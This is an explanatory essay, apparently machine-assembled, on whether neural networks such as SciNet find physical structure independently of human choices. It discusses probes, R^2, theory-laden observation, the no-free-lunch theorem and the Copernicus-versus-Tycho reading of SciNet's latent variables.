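# Whether neural networks find mathematical and physical structure free of human framing

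## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers train them on data about orbits and pendulums, tables of numbers, and written text. When researchers look inside a trained network, they sometimes find a quantity familiar from textbooks, such as an energy or an angle. They disagree about what this means. The network may have learned the quantity from the data, or the researchers may have introduced it through choices they hardly noticed making when they set up the experiment.

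In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) gave a small network called SciNet only the angles at which the Sun and Mars appear in the sky from Earth, and trained it to predict those angles for later weeks. All the information had to pass through two internal numbers, which turned out to be weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, even though the training data contained no angles measured from the Sun. This match with Copernicus's Sun-centred model may come from the solar system itself. It may also come from the choices of Iten and colleagues, who fed in angles, allowed two internal numbers, and let those numbers change from week to week only by the addition of a constant.

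They tried this because physicists' theories may be the ones that developed most easily from earlier theories rather than the simplest ones that fit the data, and a learner without that history might find different ones. Researchers still have this hope. *Discovering Physical Representation Languages* (2026) describes its programme as a move away from "curve fitting within human representations". Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, start from the premise that networks trained on physical data "must somehow learn regularities induced by the underlying physical laws". That premise is hard to deny, but a network can learn a regularity that a law produces without representing the law in any form that a physicist would write down.

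### Networks, training and latent variables

The building block of a neural network is the artificial neuron, which is a very small calculation. It takes several numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result is the neuron's activation. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's activations become the next layer's inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A trained network encodes an input as a pattern of activations, called a learned representation. In *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, Hohm (2026) writes, with justified caution, that hidden layers "presumably encode hidden regularities and correlations".

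Training sets the weights, which start out random. The trainer supplies inputs with their correct outputs, and the program measures the network's error, often by adding up the squared differences between its outputs and the correct ones. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The quantity that training minimises or maximises is called the objective. SciNet's objective was mainly the error in its predicted positions of Mars and the Sun. It had no term for heliocentric angles, so they can only have arisen as a by-product of reducing that error under the restrictions in force.

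A network with enough neurons in a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, so good predictions alone reveal little about how a network makes them. An autoencoder is a two-part network whose inner workings are easier to inspect. The encoder compresses an input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from those numbers alone. SciNet is a variant whose decoder answers a question about the input, such as where Mars will be next week, and need not rebuild all of it.

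Fifty recorded positions of a particle moving along a line at constant speed can be compressed to two latent variables without loss. A physicist would probably choose the starting position and the speed. But the positions at one second and at two seconds would predict the motion just as perfectly, because the starting position and speed can be calculated from them. Iten and colleagues write that what makes a representation good is "a choice we have to make", not a property of the physical system.

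### Models that predict text

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or a piece of a word: *Context Collapse* (2026) uses the example of "un", "der" and "stand", three fragments that a model may treat as separate tokens. Most large language models train on one task, which is to predict the next token from the ones before it. In symbols, the model estimates

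$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

and multiplying such estimates together gives the probability of a whole passage.

Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer. Its central component, attention, computes for each position in the sequence how much the other available tokens should count towards the prediction. A transformer's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once, and anything further back has no effect on the output. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), early models had a context length of around 512 tokens and recent ones reach several hundred thousand.

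Transformers can also process data other than words. Researchers can divide an orbit into tokens and train a transformer to predict the planet's next position. The context length then determines how much of the past orbit the model can use for each prediction.

### Reading a quantity out of a network

A trained network may have millions or billions of weights, so listing them doesn't explain how it works. Researchers usually use a probe, a much smaller model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how linguists and computer scientists use probes on language models, for instance to predict a word's part of speech from the activations it produces. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations. This restriction matters because a more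 powerful probe could compute the quantity itself, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the network had computed it.

The common score for probes that predict a number is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}}$$

Suppose five swings of a pendulum have energies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. The mean is 3, and the squared deviations add up to 10. If the probe misses four of the energies by half a unit and gets the other one right, the squared errors add up to 1, so $R^2$ is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on fresh data. Some researchers report the correlation $r$ instead. For a straight-line fit by least squares, scored on the data used for fitting, $R^2$ equals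 $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.81.

$R^2$ also depends on the spread of the cases. If the five energies had been 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, a narrower range, the same misses would have given an $R^2$ of 0.6, even though the probe would be just as accurate in units of energy.

Even a score of 1 does not show that training produced the encoding, because the quantity might be readable from almost any network that receives the same input. Careful researchers therefore fit the same probe to a network with random, untrained weights and compare the scores. A score of 1 also does not show that the trained network relies on the quantity. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, describe this as the difference between presence and use. To test for use, they overwrite the part of the activations that encodes the quantity and check whether the output changes accordingly,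 which is called causal intervention.

Symbolic regression instead searches for a short formula that fits a table of numbers. Given the lengths and periods of many pendulums, a successful search would return something close to $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, with a number in place of the constants. The formula is, in a sense, a discovered law, but the search runs over expressions built from the variables in the table, and a person chose to include length among them.

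### Three claims that often travel together

When someone reports that a network "discovered" a physical quantity, the report may contain up to three separate claims.

- Presence: the network holds structure that nobody labelled for it.
- Origin: the structure belongs to the domain, be it planets or whole numbers, and is no artefact of training.
- Form: no human choice fixed the shape in which the structure appears.

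Krenn, in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, a commentary on the SciNet work, writes that the network switched to a heliocentric view "without explicitly being told to do so". That is accurate as a claim about presence, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about form. The original paper is worded more cautiously on form, describing SciNet as using heliocentric angles "when forced to find a representation" whose variables change in a very simple way. Philosophers of science call observation theory-laden when what an observer sees depends on the theory the observer already holds. The claim about form is the ambitious one, since it amounts to saying that a network can escape the equivalent of this dependence.

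A thought experiment with a bath of water shows how some of these claims can be true without the others. Three instruments stand in the bath: a sealed flask of gas with a pressure gauge, a wire with a meter that measures its electrical resistance, and a glass tube of mercury with engraved marks. Someone heats and cools the water at random and records the three readings every minute. An autoencoder with a single latent variable then learns to reconstruct all three readings from that one number. It can succeed because all three depend on the water's temperature. Suppose also that the decoder outputs the latent variable unchanged as its estimate of the mercury reading.

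Presence holds, since no one told the network that the three columns had a common cause. Origin also holds, and we can check this by pairing each pressure with a resistance and a mercury reading from other minutes, picked at random. One latent variable then no longer suffices, so the link between the columns came from the water.

The form of the latent variable is not free of human framing. If the engraver marked the tube in Celsius, the latent variable comes out in Celsius, and if in Fahrenheit, it comes out as $F = 1.8C + 32$. Nothing about the water determines which scale is used. A linear probe would not detect the difference, because its weight and constant absorb the 1.8 and the 32, leaving $R^2$ unchanged.

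One might object that the mercury tube is a thermometer, so temperature was in the data from the start. Without the tube, the autoencoder still needs one number to relate pressure to resistance, but nothing ties that number to either scale. Depending on the architecture and the random starting weights, the number may be any smooth function of temperature that always rises or always falls as temperature increases. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) points out the same freedom in mechanics: if the energy $E$ stays constant during a motion, so do $E^2$ and every other function of $E$. A search for a quantity that stays constant cannot by itself distinguish between them.

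Form is only partly arbitrary. Baths at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Their order is the same on both scales, and on both the second gap is twice the first. The ratios of the readings differ, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Physics can also narrow the choice of scale. The pressure of an ideal gas at fixed volume falls linearly towards zero at −273.15 degrees Celsius, which gives temperature a natural zero, though the size of a degree remains a convention. So the useful question about form is usually how much of it stays the same when people choose different conventions.

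A structure can satisfy presence but not origin. If the technician always heats the bath in the morning, a network that also receives light-sensor readings may develop a latent variable that mixes warmth with daylight. The mixture is in the network and nobody labelled it, but it reflects the technician's schedule rather than the physics of water.

### Where human framing can enter

Human framing here means any human choice that affects which structure a network acquires or which structure its investigators report. It can enter at six points.

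1. Variables and sampling: people decide what to record, in which coordinates and over which cases, and *Reconstructing Galactic Gravitational Potentials from Stellar Kinematics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) counts the coordinate system and the scales among the choices that "shape what the network must learn".
2. Objective: the error that training minimises determines which information is worth keeping and which the network can drop at no cost.
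3. Architecture: designers set the number of latent variables and the context length, and some go further and build a conservation law into the network so that it holds whatever the data look like.
4. Training text: a model that completes "The Earth revolves around the ..." with "sun", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), has learned from sentences by people who already knew the answer.
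5. Method of analysis: a probe can only test for a property that someone thought of in advance, a limitation that Belinkov counts as inherent to the method.
6. Naming: someone decides that an internal number deserves to be called an energy or a heliocentric angle, and someone else writes the headline, as in Freethink's *A neural network discovered Copernicus' heliocentricity on its own*.

One can test any of these by changing one choice, keeping the others fixed, and seeing what in the learned structure stays the same. In the bath experiment, putting new marks on the mercury tube changes every value of the latent variable but not the order of the baths, so only the values depend on the marks. However, structure that survives a change of marks may still depend on the use of a single latent variable or on the choice of instruments, and finding out requires varying those too.

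## Whether anything can be learned without prior assumptions

There is an argument that would settle the question without anyone looking inside a network. It goes roughly like this:

1. Every observation depends on some theory, so a dataset already reflects what the people who collected it believed.
2. Any finite dataset fits endlessly many generalisations, which disagree about cases nobody has seen.
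3. A learner therefore needs some preference among generalisations before it starts, and averaged over everything that might be true, no preference beats any other.
4. People supplied the preference, so whatever structure the network finds is a projection of human assumptions.

Much of this argument is right, but its last step is flawed, because the need for some assumption does not establish where the result came from.

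### Deciding what to record

Philosophers mostly associate the thesis that observation is theory-laden with N. R. Hanson and Thomas Kuhn, who defended it around 1960. The physicist Pierre Duhem probably reached it about 50 years earlier, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) retells Kuhn's example of Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian sees a stone held back from falling, and records its weight, the height it was raised to and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo sees part of a circular motion, and records the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Symbolic regression on the Aristotelian's data could not return the pendulum formula, because the data don't include the radius or the time per swing.

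Theory can also distort what people do record. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began to draw the splashes of falling drops as he saw them in flashes of light, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he saw that the splashes were irregular. He then found that some of his old drawings also showed irregular splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents. So even when a belief strongly influences what people record, a change of instrument can overcome that influence.

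Not everyone accepts in full the thesis that observation cannot be separated from theory. *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science* finds the main arguments for it inconclusive. But the projection argument relies only on the modest version, that somebody has to decide what to record.

### Too many rules for the same data

Suppose a particle is at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The obvious rule, $x = 2t$, puts it at 10 metres after 5 seconds. But every rule of the following form fits the four positions equally well, whatever the number $c$:

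$$x = 2t + c\,(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)(t-4)$$

The added term is zero at all four recorded times. At 5 seconds the rule gives $10 + 24c$, so choosing $c$ can put the particle at any position. A fifth measurement would rule out most of these formulas, but adding a fifth factor to the product would give new ones that fit all five measurements. In a 19th-century passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, John Stuart Mill warned more generally that two conflicting hypotheses may both account for everything known, and that "there are probably a thousand more which are equally possible".

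The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of 1954 shows why calling $x = 2t$ simpler isn't enough to justify choosing it. An object is "grue" if someone first examines it before 1 January 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Suppose a very simple learner always predicts the most frequent label in its data, and its data are a thousand green emeralds, all examined before 2030.

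If the table has the labels green and blue, the learner predicts that the first emerald of 2030 will be green. If the labels are grue and bleen, the same thousand stones are all grue, so the learner predicts that the emerald will be grue, which for one first examined in 2030 means blue. The same learner therefore makes opposite predictions from the same stones, depending on the labels.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't disqualify it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, "green" is the word that needs a date, since it means grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards. A spectrometer helps somewhat, because it measures wavelength without a clock, but someone still has to choose to record wavelength.

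### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert turned this worry into a theorem in the 1990s. Take a finite set of inputs, let each have one of two labels, and let $F$ be the set of all possible labellings. For a labelling $f$, let $L(A, f)$ be the share of unseen inputs that a learner $A$ gets wrong after training on the labels of the others. Then for every learner $A$:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} L(A, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

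Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ ways to label the kinds tasty or not. Someone has tried six kinds and liked none, which leaves four possibilities for the other two. The table gives the error of three learners in each case.

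| Prediction for the two untried kinds | Neither is tasty | Only the first is | Only the second is | Both are | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Across all possible problems, a learner that predicts past patterns will continue does no better on average than one that predicts they will reverse. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent in this sense. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing the model that predicts them best, would be no more justified than choosing the model that predicts them worst.

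However, the average itself assumes that all 256 labellings deserve equal weight, which means the six bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who called this a universe "in which learning is impossible", and they argue that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights and has not done so. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert admits that functions on which the perverse method wins are difficult to produce, although the theorem guarantees that, weighted by performance, there are as many of them as functions on which it loses. This difficulty is what one would expect if the functions people meet in practice are unlike most of those in the average.

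A weaker result, which needs no weighting, is that for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Some inductive bias is therefore unavoidable, and in the case of latent variables, even unlimited data do not remove the need for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take a second input, a model, which is a set of candidate rules. A Bayesian algorithm, which starts with a prior probability for each candidate and updates it as data arrive, has no output until someone supplies the prior. This makes the assumption explicit, and researchers can replace it without changing the data or the algorithm.

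### Andrews on the theory-free ideal

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, uses the theorem to criticise what the paper calls the theory-free ideal, the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. Andrews does not object to the milder view that theory should not prejudge a result, but argues that the ideal hides the places where theory enters anyway, so nobody examines it there. Andrews lists five such places: problem formulation, data collection and curation, and model design, training and evaluation. "Theory" here means any prior conception of what one is studying.

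Andrews's favourable example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the folded shape of a protein. Its designers used theory openly. They gave it related protein sequences along with the one to be folded, because parts of a protein that mutate together may well touch. They added terms to the training objective that penalise chemically impossible bonds. They judged the predictions against structures that experimenters had already worked out.

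A popular way of analysing gene activity in single cells is a cautionary example. Researchers measure thousands of genes in up to millions of cells. They reduce the data to a few tens of dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points together, and interpret the clusters on the plot as biologically meaningful groups of cells. Advocates recommend the procedure as data-driven and free of human bias.

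Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested this kind of flattening in 2021 on a simple high-dimensional shape whose structure they already knew. Nobody could have inferred the shape from the plot, which also showed groupings that the original did not have. In a study of real cells, a biologist might have reported such a grouping as a discovery, even though it came from the flattening and not from the cells.

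Andrews's two cases are good evidence that unexamined assumptions can produce structure that isn't in the data, but weaker evidence that adding theory solves the problem. The cases differ in many ways besides their openness about theory. AlphaFold had correct protein structures to train on, while the cell plots had no right answers to compare against. And the check that exposed the faulty plots required no biology, only a shape for which the right answer was known.

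### What "theory-agnostic" can mean

A million green emeralds support "green" and "grue" equally, just as a thousand do, so more data of this kind cannot decide between them. The best-known statement of the opposing view, Chris Anderson's 2008 *Wired* article "The End of Theory", therefore cannot be literally right that with enough data the numbers "speak for themselves".

Some philosophers have defended a more careful version. Srećković, Berber and Filipović, whom Andrews criticises, call machine learning theory-agnostic because it makes no prior assumptions "concerning the mechanism of the target phenomenon". Florian Boge says that computer simulation begins with a conception of the thing under study, whereas deep learning begins with a conception of the data. The no-free-lunch theorem does not refute either claim, because it requires a learner to have some bias but not necessarily one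 about the phenomenon being studied, such as proteins or planets.

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) try to settle the dispute by separating the building of a model from its use. They start from a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its equations include no path from infected back to susceptible, because the modellers assumed that people who have had the disease are immune. Nobody could have written these equations without immunology. By contrast, an engineer building an image classifier can choose a type of network because the data are images, whatever the images show. The same type can distinguish cats from dogs or moles from melanomas.

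Termine and colleagues call such steps theory-indifferent, though they note that engineers sometimes do use domain theory, as with AlphaFold. A model built through theory-indifferent steps can still contain theory. Biologists organise their databases by biological concepts, and a model trained on those data absorbs the concepts without anyone intending it. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection.

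Scientists find theory hard to avoid when they want to use a model for more than prediction. In 2011 Capriotti and Altman trained a classifier to tell cancer-causing mutations from neutral ones, with 51 numbers describing each mutation. They compared its results with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, and terms such as "growth" and "kinase activity" scored high for the cancer-causing mutations. Biologists could learn from the comparison what the model had picked up, but only in terms they already had. Researchers who interpret a network with probes face the same limitation.

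The paper supports theory-indifference with examples and leaves the question of how common the practice is to future studies. The examples do show that the practice is possible, contrary to the projection argument.

### From needing an assumption to projecting a result

The oatmeal example shows how a generic assumption can make learning possible. If a learner assumes that at most one of the three features matters, only 8 of the 256 labellings remain: all kinds are tasty, none are, or, for one of the features, only the kinds with it are tasty or only the kinds without it are. The learner then tries three bowls, one with only heat, one with only brightness and one with only smell. Each of the eight possible sets of verdicts matches exactly one of the remaining labellings, so the learner can label the five untried kinds. For example, if only the bowl with smell is tasty, the rule must be that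 the kinds with smell are tasty and the others are not.

The assumption eliminated 248 labellings, more than the bowls did. But it applies equally to all three features, so the learner needed the bowls to identify smell as the answer. The assumption may still be false. If only bowls that are both hot and bright are tasty, all three test bowls are bad, and the learner concludes that every kind is bad, which is wrong for two kinds.

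Many neural networks have generic biases, such as smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs should give similar outputs, and locality, the assumption that neighbouring pixels or moments are more closely related than distant ones. By contrast, if a designer builds a conservation law into the architecture, finding that the network conserves energy only recovers what the designer put in. SciNet's rule that its two internal numbers grow by a constant each week is harder to classify. The rule does not refer to planets, but it happens to suit steady motion around the Sun.

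Generic assumptions can be enough to learn a great deal. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a great deal of structure, and that a preference for low complexity is enough to learn data that are also low in complexity. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, whereas a typical random string needs one about as long as itself. Nearly all possible strings are of this random kind, so they dominate the no-free-lunch theorem's average over all possible data, but they are rare in practice.

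*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise holds that induction provably works, given a preference for simple theories and a general bias towards structured environments. It concedes that justifying this bias by its past success would be circular. Goodman's riddle also partly applies to the definition, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This difference hardly matters for long data but can decide which rule counts as simpler when the data are short.

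Learning does require some assumption, but the conclusion about projection does not follow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a similar criticism that Elliott Sober made of David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher who doubted that anyone could justify reasoning from the past to the future. Sober objected that Hume went from "every such inference needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every such inference needs". The projection argument goes from "every result needs some assumption" to "people's assumptions determine the result", which has to be checked case by case.

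One way to check whether an assumption determined a result is to keep the assumption and ask whether the data could still have given a different result. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops, he assumed that charge comes in equal units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on observation points out that he might still have found no single stable value.

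The same experiment can also be done under a different assumption. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel of light along two arms at right angles, hoping to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They assumed that the arms did not shrink as they moved, but assuming that the arms did shrink would have had no practical effect on the result. In chemistry, Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test in which the level of water in a tube was supposed to measure phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning released. Lavoisier later stopped believing in phlogiston and interpreted the same test as measuring oxygen, but he continued to report the same water levels as Priestley.

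These cases suggest that when researchers vary one human choice, as with the marks on the mercury tube, whatever a network still finds counts as discovered, as far as that choice goes. Lavoisier's water levels did not depend on phlogiston theory but may have depended on the purity of the gases. Doboszewski and Elder, whose work on black-hole data the encyclopedia describes, recommend, among other things, weakening an assumption step by step and widening the error bars to cover the change in the result.

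The test can also mislead if the new choice throws away information, so a fair variation must leave the relevant facts recoverable. If someone deletes the smell column from the oatmeal table, no learner will find that smell matters, but this does not show that the earlier finding was a projection.

A learner that assumes only one feature matters can still miss a rule if the same information is recorded differently. Suppose that hot bowls are tasty, and that someone replaces the column for heat with one that marks bowls that are either both hot and bright or neither. No information is lost, because the new column and the brightness column together still show which bowls are hot. But the rule now depends on two columns, so the learner can no longer find it. The assumption seemed generic only because someone had already chosen columns that suited it.

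## How the choice of input variables shapes what a network finds

Astronomers can record the same night sky using different sets of variables, much as someone could recode the oatmeal table, so SciNet's result with Mars and the Sun can be tested the same way. Iten and colleagues wanted to make as few prior assumptions about physical systems as possible, and they documented the ones they kept, so we can work out how most of those assumptions affected the result.

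### How SciNet answers questions

SciNet is modelled on a physicist who reduces measurements to a few parameters and later answers questions using only those parameters. For a pendulum, the encoder might receive fifty positions, and the decoder might be asked where the pendulum will be after 7 seconds. Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer, so training does nothing to preserve a property that the questions don't cover.

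Iten and colleagues also wanted the latent variables to be statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Their reasoning was that physically relevant parameters can usually vary separately. To encourage independence, they had the encoder output a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each latent variable, drew its actual value at random from that range, and used an objective of roughly this form:

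$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the network's answer $\hat a$ and the correct answer $a$. The second is a penalty weighted by $\beta$. It is smallest when $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ for every input, which makes the latent variable pure noise. So a latent variable carries information only if doing so lowers the prediction error by more than it raises the weighted penalty.

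### A pendulum, a collision and two qubits

For a damped pendulum, Iten and colleagues varied the spring constant $\kappa$ and the damping factor $b$, and gave the network three latent variables. After training, one latent variable varied almost linearly with $b$, another varied with $\kappa$, and the third stayed nearly constant. The predicted positions were off by less than 2% of the starting amplitude.

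This match with the textbook depends on which quantities Iten and colleagues varied. The motion depends only on the ratios $\kappa/m$ and $b/m$, which were equal to $\kappa$ and $b$ because they fixed the mass $m$ at 1 kilogram. If they had varied the mass too, two latent variables would still have been enough, but a light pendulum would have had high values of both ratios. The ratios would then no longer have been independent, and a preference for independent latent variables would have favoured some other pair. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that the textbook parameters emerged "under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling".

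In the collision example, a free particle hits another that rotates on the end of a rod. The encoder receives five noisy positions of each particle before the collision. The question contains five positions of the free particle afterwards, and the decoder has to predict where the rotating one will be. Iten and colleagues allowed a single latent variable, and it came to track the total angular momentum. Since angular momentum is conserved, the rotating particle's angular momentum after the collision is the total minus the free particle's, which can be calculated from the question. The total is therefore all the decoder needs from before the collision. The researchers didn't build the conservation law into the network, but they chose a question that is easiest to answer by using it.

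The quantum example concerns qubits, systems such as an electron's spin that give one of two results when measured. SciNet received the probabilities of 10 fixed measurements on one qubit, or 30 on a pair, and had to predict the probability for a further measurement. The error fell as Iten and colleagues added latent variables, until there were two for one qubit and six for a pair. These counts match quantum mechanics, which describes $n$ qubits by $2^n$ complex numbers, or $2 \times 2^n$ real ones. Two of the real numbers are redundant, which leaves $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$ for one qubit and $2 \times 4 - 2 = 6$ for a pair.

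The number of latent variables needed is probably SciNet's most robust result, because it stays the same whichever coordinates are used for the state. Iten and colleagues prove that the smallest possible number equals the number of independent quantities needed to answer the questions, provided the decoder is smooth. Without smoothness, a single number with enough decimal places could store everything. When they used input measurements that did not fully determine the state, the error stayed high however many latent variables they allowed. However, the count does not show which two or six quantities the network uses, and Iten and colleagues found these hard to interpret.

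### Why a constant step selects angles from the Sun

In the planetary example, the inputs are the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, $\theta_S$ and $\theta_M$, measured against the fixed stars. Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations, which cover the roughly 70 years of Copernicus's life, with Earth and Mars moving at constant speed on circular orbits. The encoder receives the angles at one moment only. In symbols, the rule that its two latent variables $r$ grow by a constant each week is

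$$r(t + 1\ \text{week}) = r(t) + b$$

Training sets the constants $b$, and the decoder turns each week's $r$ back into the two angles seen from Earth. The decoder's typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees.

Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687. If both orbits are circular and Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth, the angles change as follows.

| Angle | Change per week |
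|---|---|
| Sun seen from Earth | always +6.9° |
| Earth seen from the Sun | always +6.9° |
| Mars seen from the Sun | always +3.7° |
| Mars seen from Earth | between +4.9° and −2.5° |

Mars appears to move backwards when Earth overtakes it. A latent variable that changes by the same amount every week cannot follow an angle that sometimes reverses, so the update rule excludes $\theta_M$. It permits the angle of Mars as seen from the Sun, and any weighted sum of the heliocentric angles of Earth and Mars, because both angles grow steadily. Their sum, for example, grows by 10.6 degrees a week and their difference by 3.2. Iten and colleagues found weighted sums of this kind. They recognised them by plotting the latent variables against the heliocentric angles, which they already had in mind as a hypothesis.

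The rule works so well because the simulated orbits are circles. The real Mars moves faster when it is closer to the Sun, and its weekly advance as seen from the Sun varies from about 3.1 to 4.4 degrees. A latent variable with a constant step would have to follow the angle Mars would have if it moved uniformly, which can differ from its true angle by more than 10 degrees. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis raised a related objection in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019). The orbit of Mars is tilted 1.8 degrees against Earth's, so the planet also moves north and south in the sky. Ptolemy and Copernicus both had to account for this motion, but SciNet's data did not include it.

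### Copernicus or Tycho

Krenn describes the result as a switch from a geocentric to a heliocentric "worldview". If that is right, an Earth-centred astronomer should not be able to use the same two numbers. But simple geometry shows that one can. The Sun as seen from Earth lies in exactly the opposite direction to Earth as seen from the Sun:

$$\varphi_E = \theta_S + 180^\circ$$

So the input already contained one of the two heliocentric angles, apart from a half turn. Only the other, the angle $\varphi_M$ of Mars as seen from the Sun, was new.

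In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a system in which the Earth stands still, the Sun circles the Earth, and the other planets circle the Sun. To find Mars in this system, one goes from the Earth to the Sun and from there to Mars. With $R_E$ for the distance between Earth and Sun and $R_M$ for the distance between Mars and Sun, Mars lies in the direction of

$$R_E(\cos\theta_S, \sin\theta_S) + R_M(\cos\varphi_M, \sin\varphi_M).$$

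In the system of Copernicus, one subtracts the Earth's position from that of Mars:

$$R_M(\cos\varphi_M, \sin\varphi_M) - R_E(\cos\varphi_E, \sin\varphi_E).$$

A half turn reverses the sign of both the cosine and the sine, so the two expressions are equal. The same latent variables, with the same weekly steps, fit both systems. Adding the two parts of Tycho's expression in the opposite order gives a simplified Ptolemaic model, in which Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. SciNet's data and latent variables therefore do not favour Copernicus over Tycho. Astronomers decided between the two systems using other evidence, including small yearly shifts in the positions of the stars.

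Marcus and Davis point out that the network's two numbers could be "angles from two different central points". Tycho's system fits this reading, with one angle measured from the Earth and the other from the Sun. Marcus and Davis also claim that all the real work of Copernicus's discovery happened before the network received any data, which seems too strong. The data did not contain $\varphi_M$, and the encoder learned to compute it, in combination with the other angle, without anyone labelling it. The network found the steady motion of Mars around the Sun but did not find that the Earth moves.

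### The same sky in other columns

If the astronomer supplies $\theta_S$ and the gap between Mars and the Sun, $\theta_M - \theta_S$, instead of the original two angles, the encoder can recover $\theta_M$ by adding them. The update rule therefore still leads to the same weighted sums of heliocentric angles. SciNet differs here from the oatmeal learner, which failed when someone recoded its columns because it could not combine them.

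The constant-step update rule matters much more. If the network could use any function to get from one week to the next, the encoder could pass on $\theta_S$ and $\theta_M$ unchanged, because these two angles already determine where both planets are. The transformers that other researchers have trained on orbits have no constant-step rule, so there is less reason to expect them to find heliocentric angles.

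Changes that do remove information have larger effects. If the astronomer records only the angle between Mars and the Sun, and asks the network only about that angle, it needs just one latent variable, which represents neither Earth's orbit nor Mars's. The variable changes by 3.2 degrees a week and completes a full circle in about 780 days, the time between one occasion when Earth overtakes Mars and the next.

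Replacing Mars with Venus causes a different problem, because one week's angles are not enough to determine where Venus is. The orbit of Mars encloses the Earth's, so a line of sight from Earth crosses it at only one point. The orbit of Venus lies inside the Earth's, so a line of sight to Venus generally crosses it twice, once on the near side and once on the far side. The encoder would need a second week's angles to tell which point is correct. Training on video would avoid the choice of angles, but someone would still have to choose a viewpoint from which the relevant motion is visible.

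### Why independence does not pick out the latent variables

Statisticians study this freedom under the name of identifiability. Let $g$ be the function that turns the true latent variables into observations $x$, and let $\hat g$ be the corresponding function in a rival model. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) defines a model as identifiable up to a transformation $A$ if

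$$p_{\hat\Theta}(x) = p_\Theta(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat g = g \circ A.$$

Any other model that produces the same distribution of observations differs from the true one only by $A$, which might be a change of scale or order. SciNet's constant-step rule can at best narrow the representation to weighted sums of the heliocentric angles. This makes precise the remark by Iten and colleagues that people have to choose what makes a representation good.

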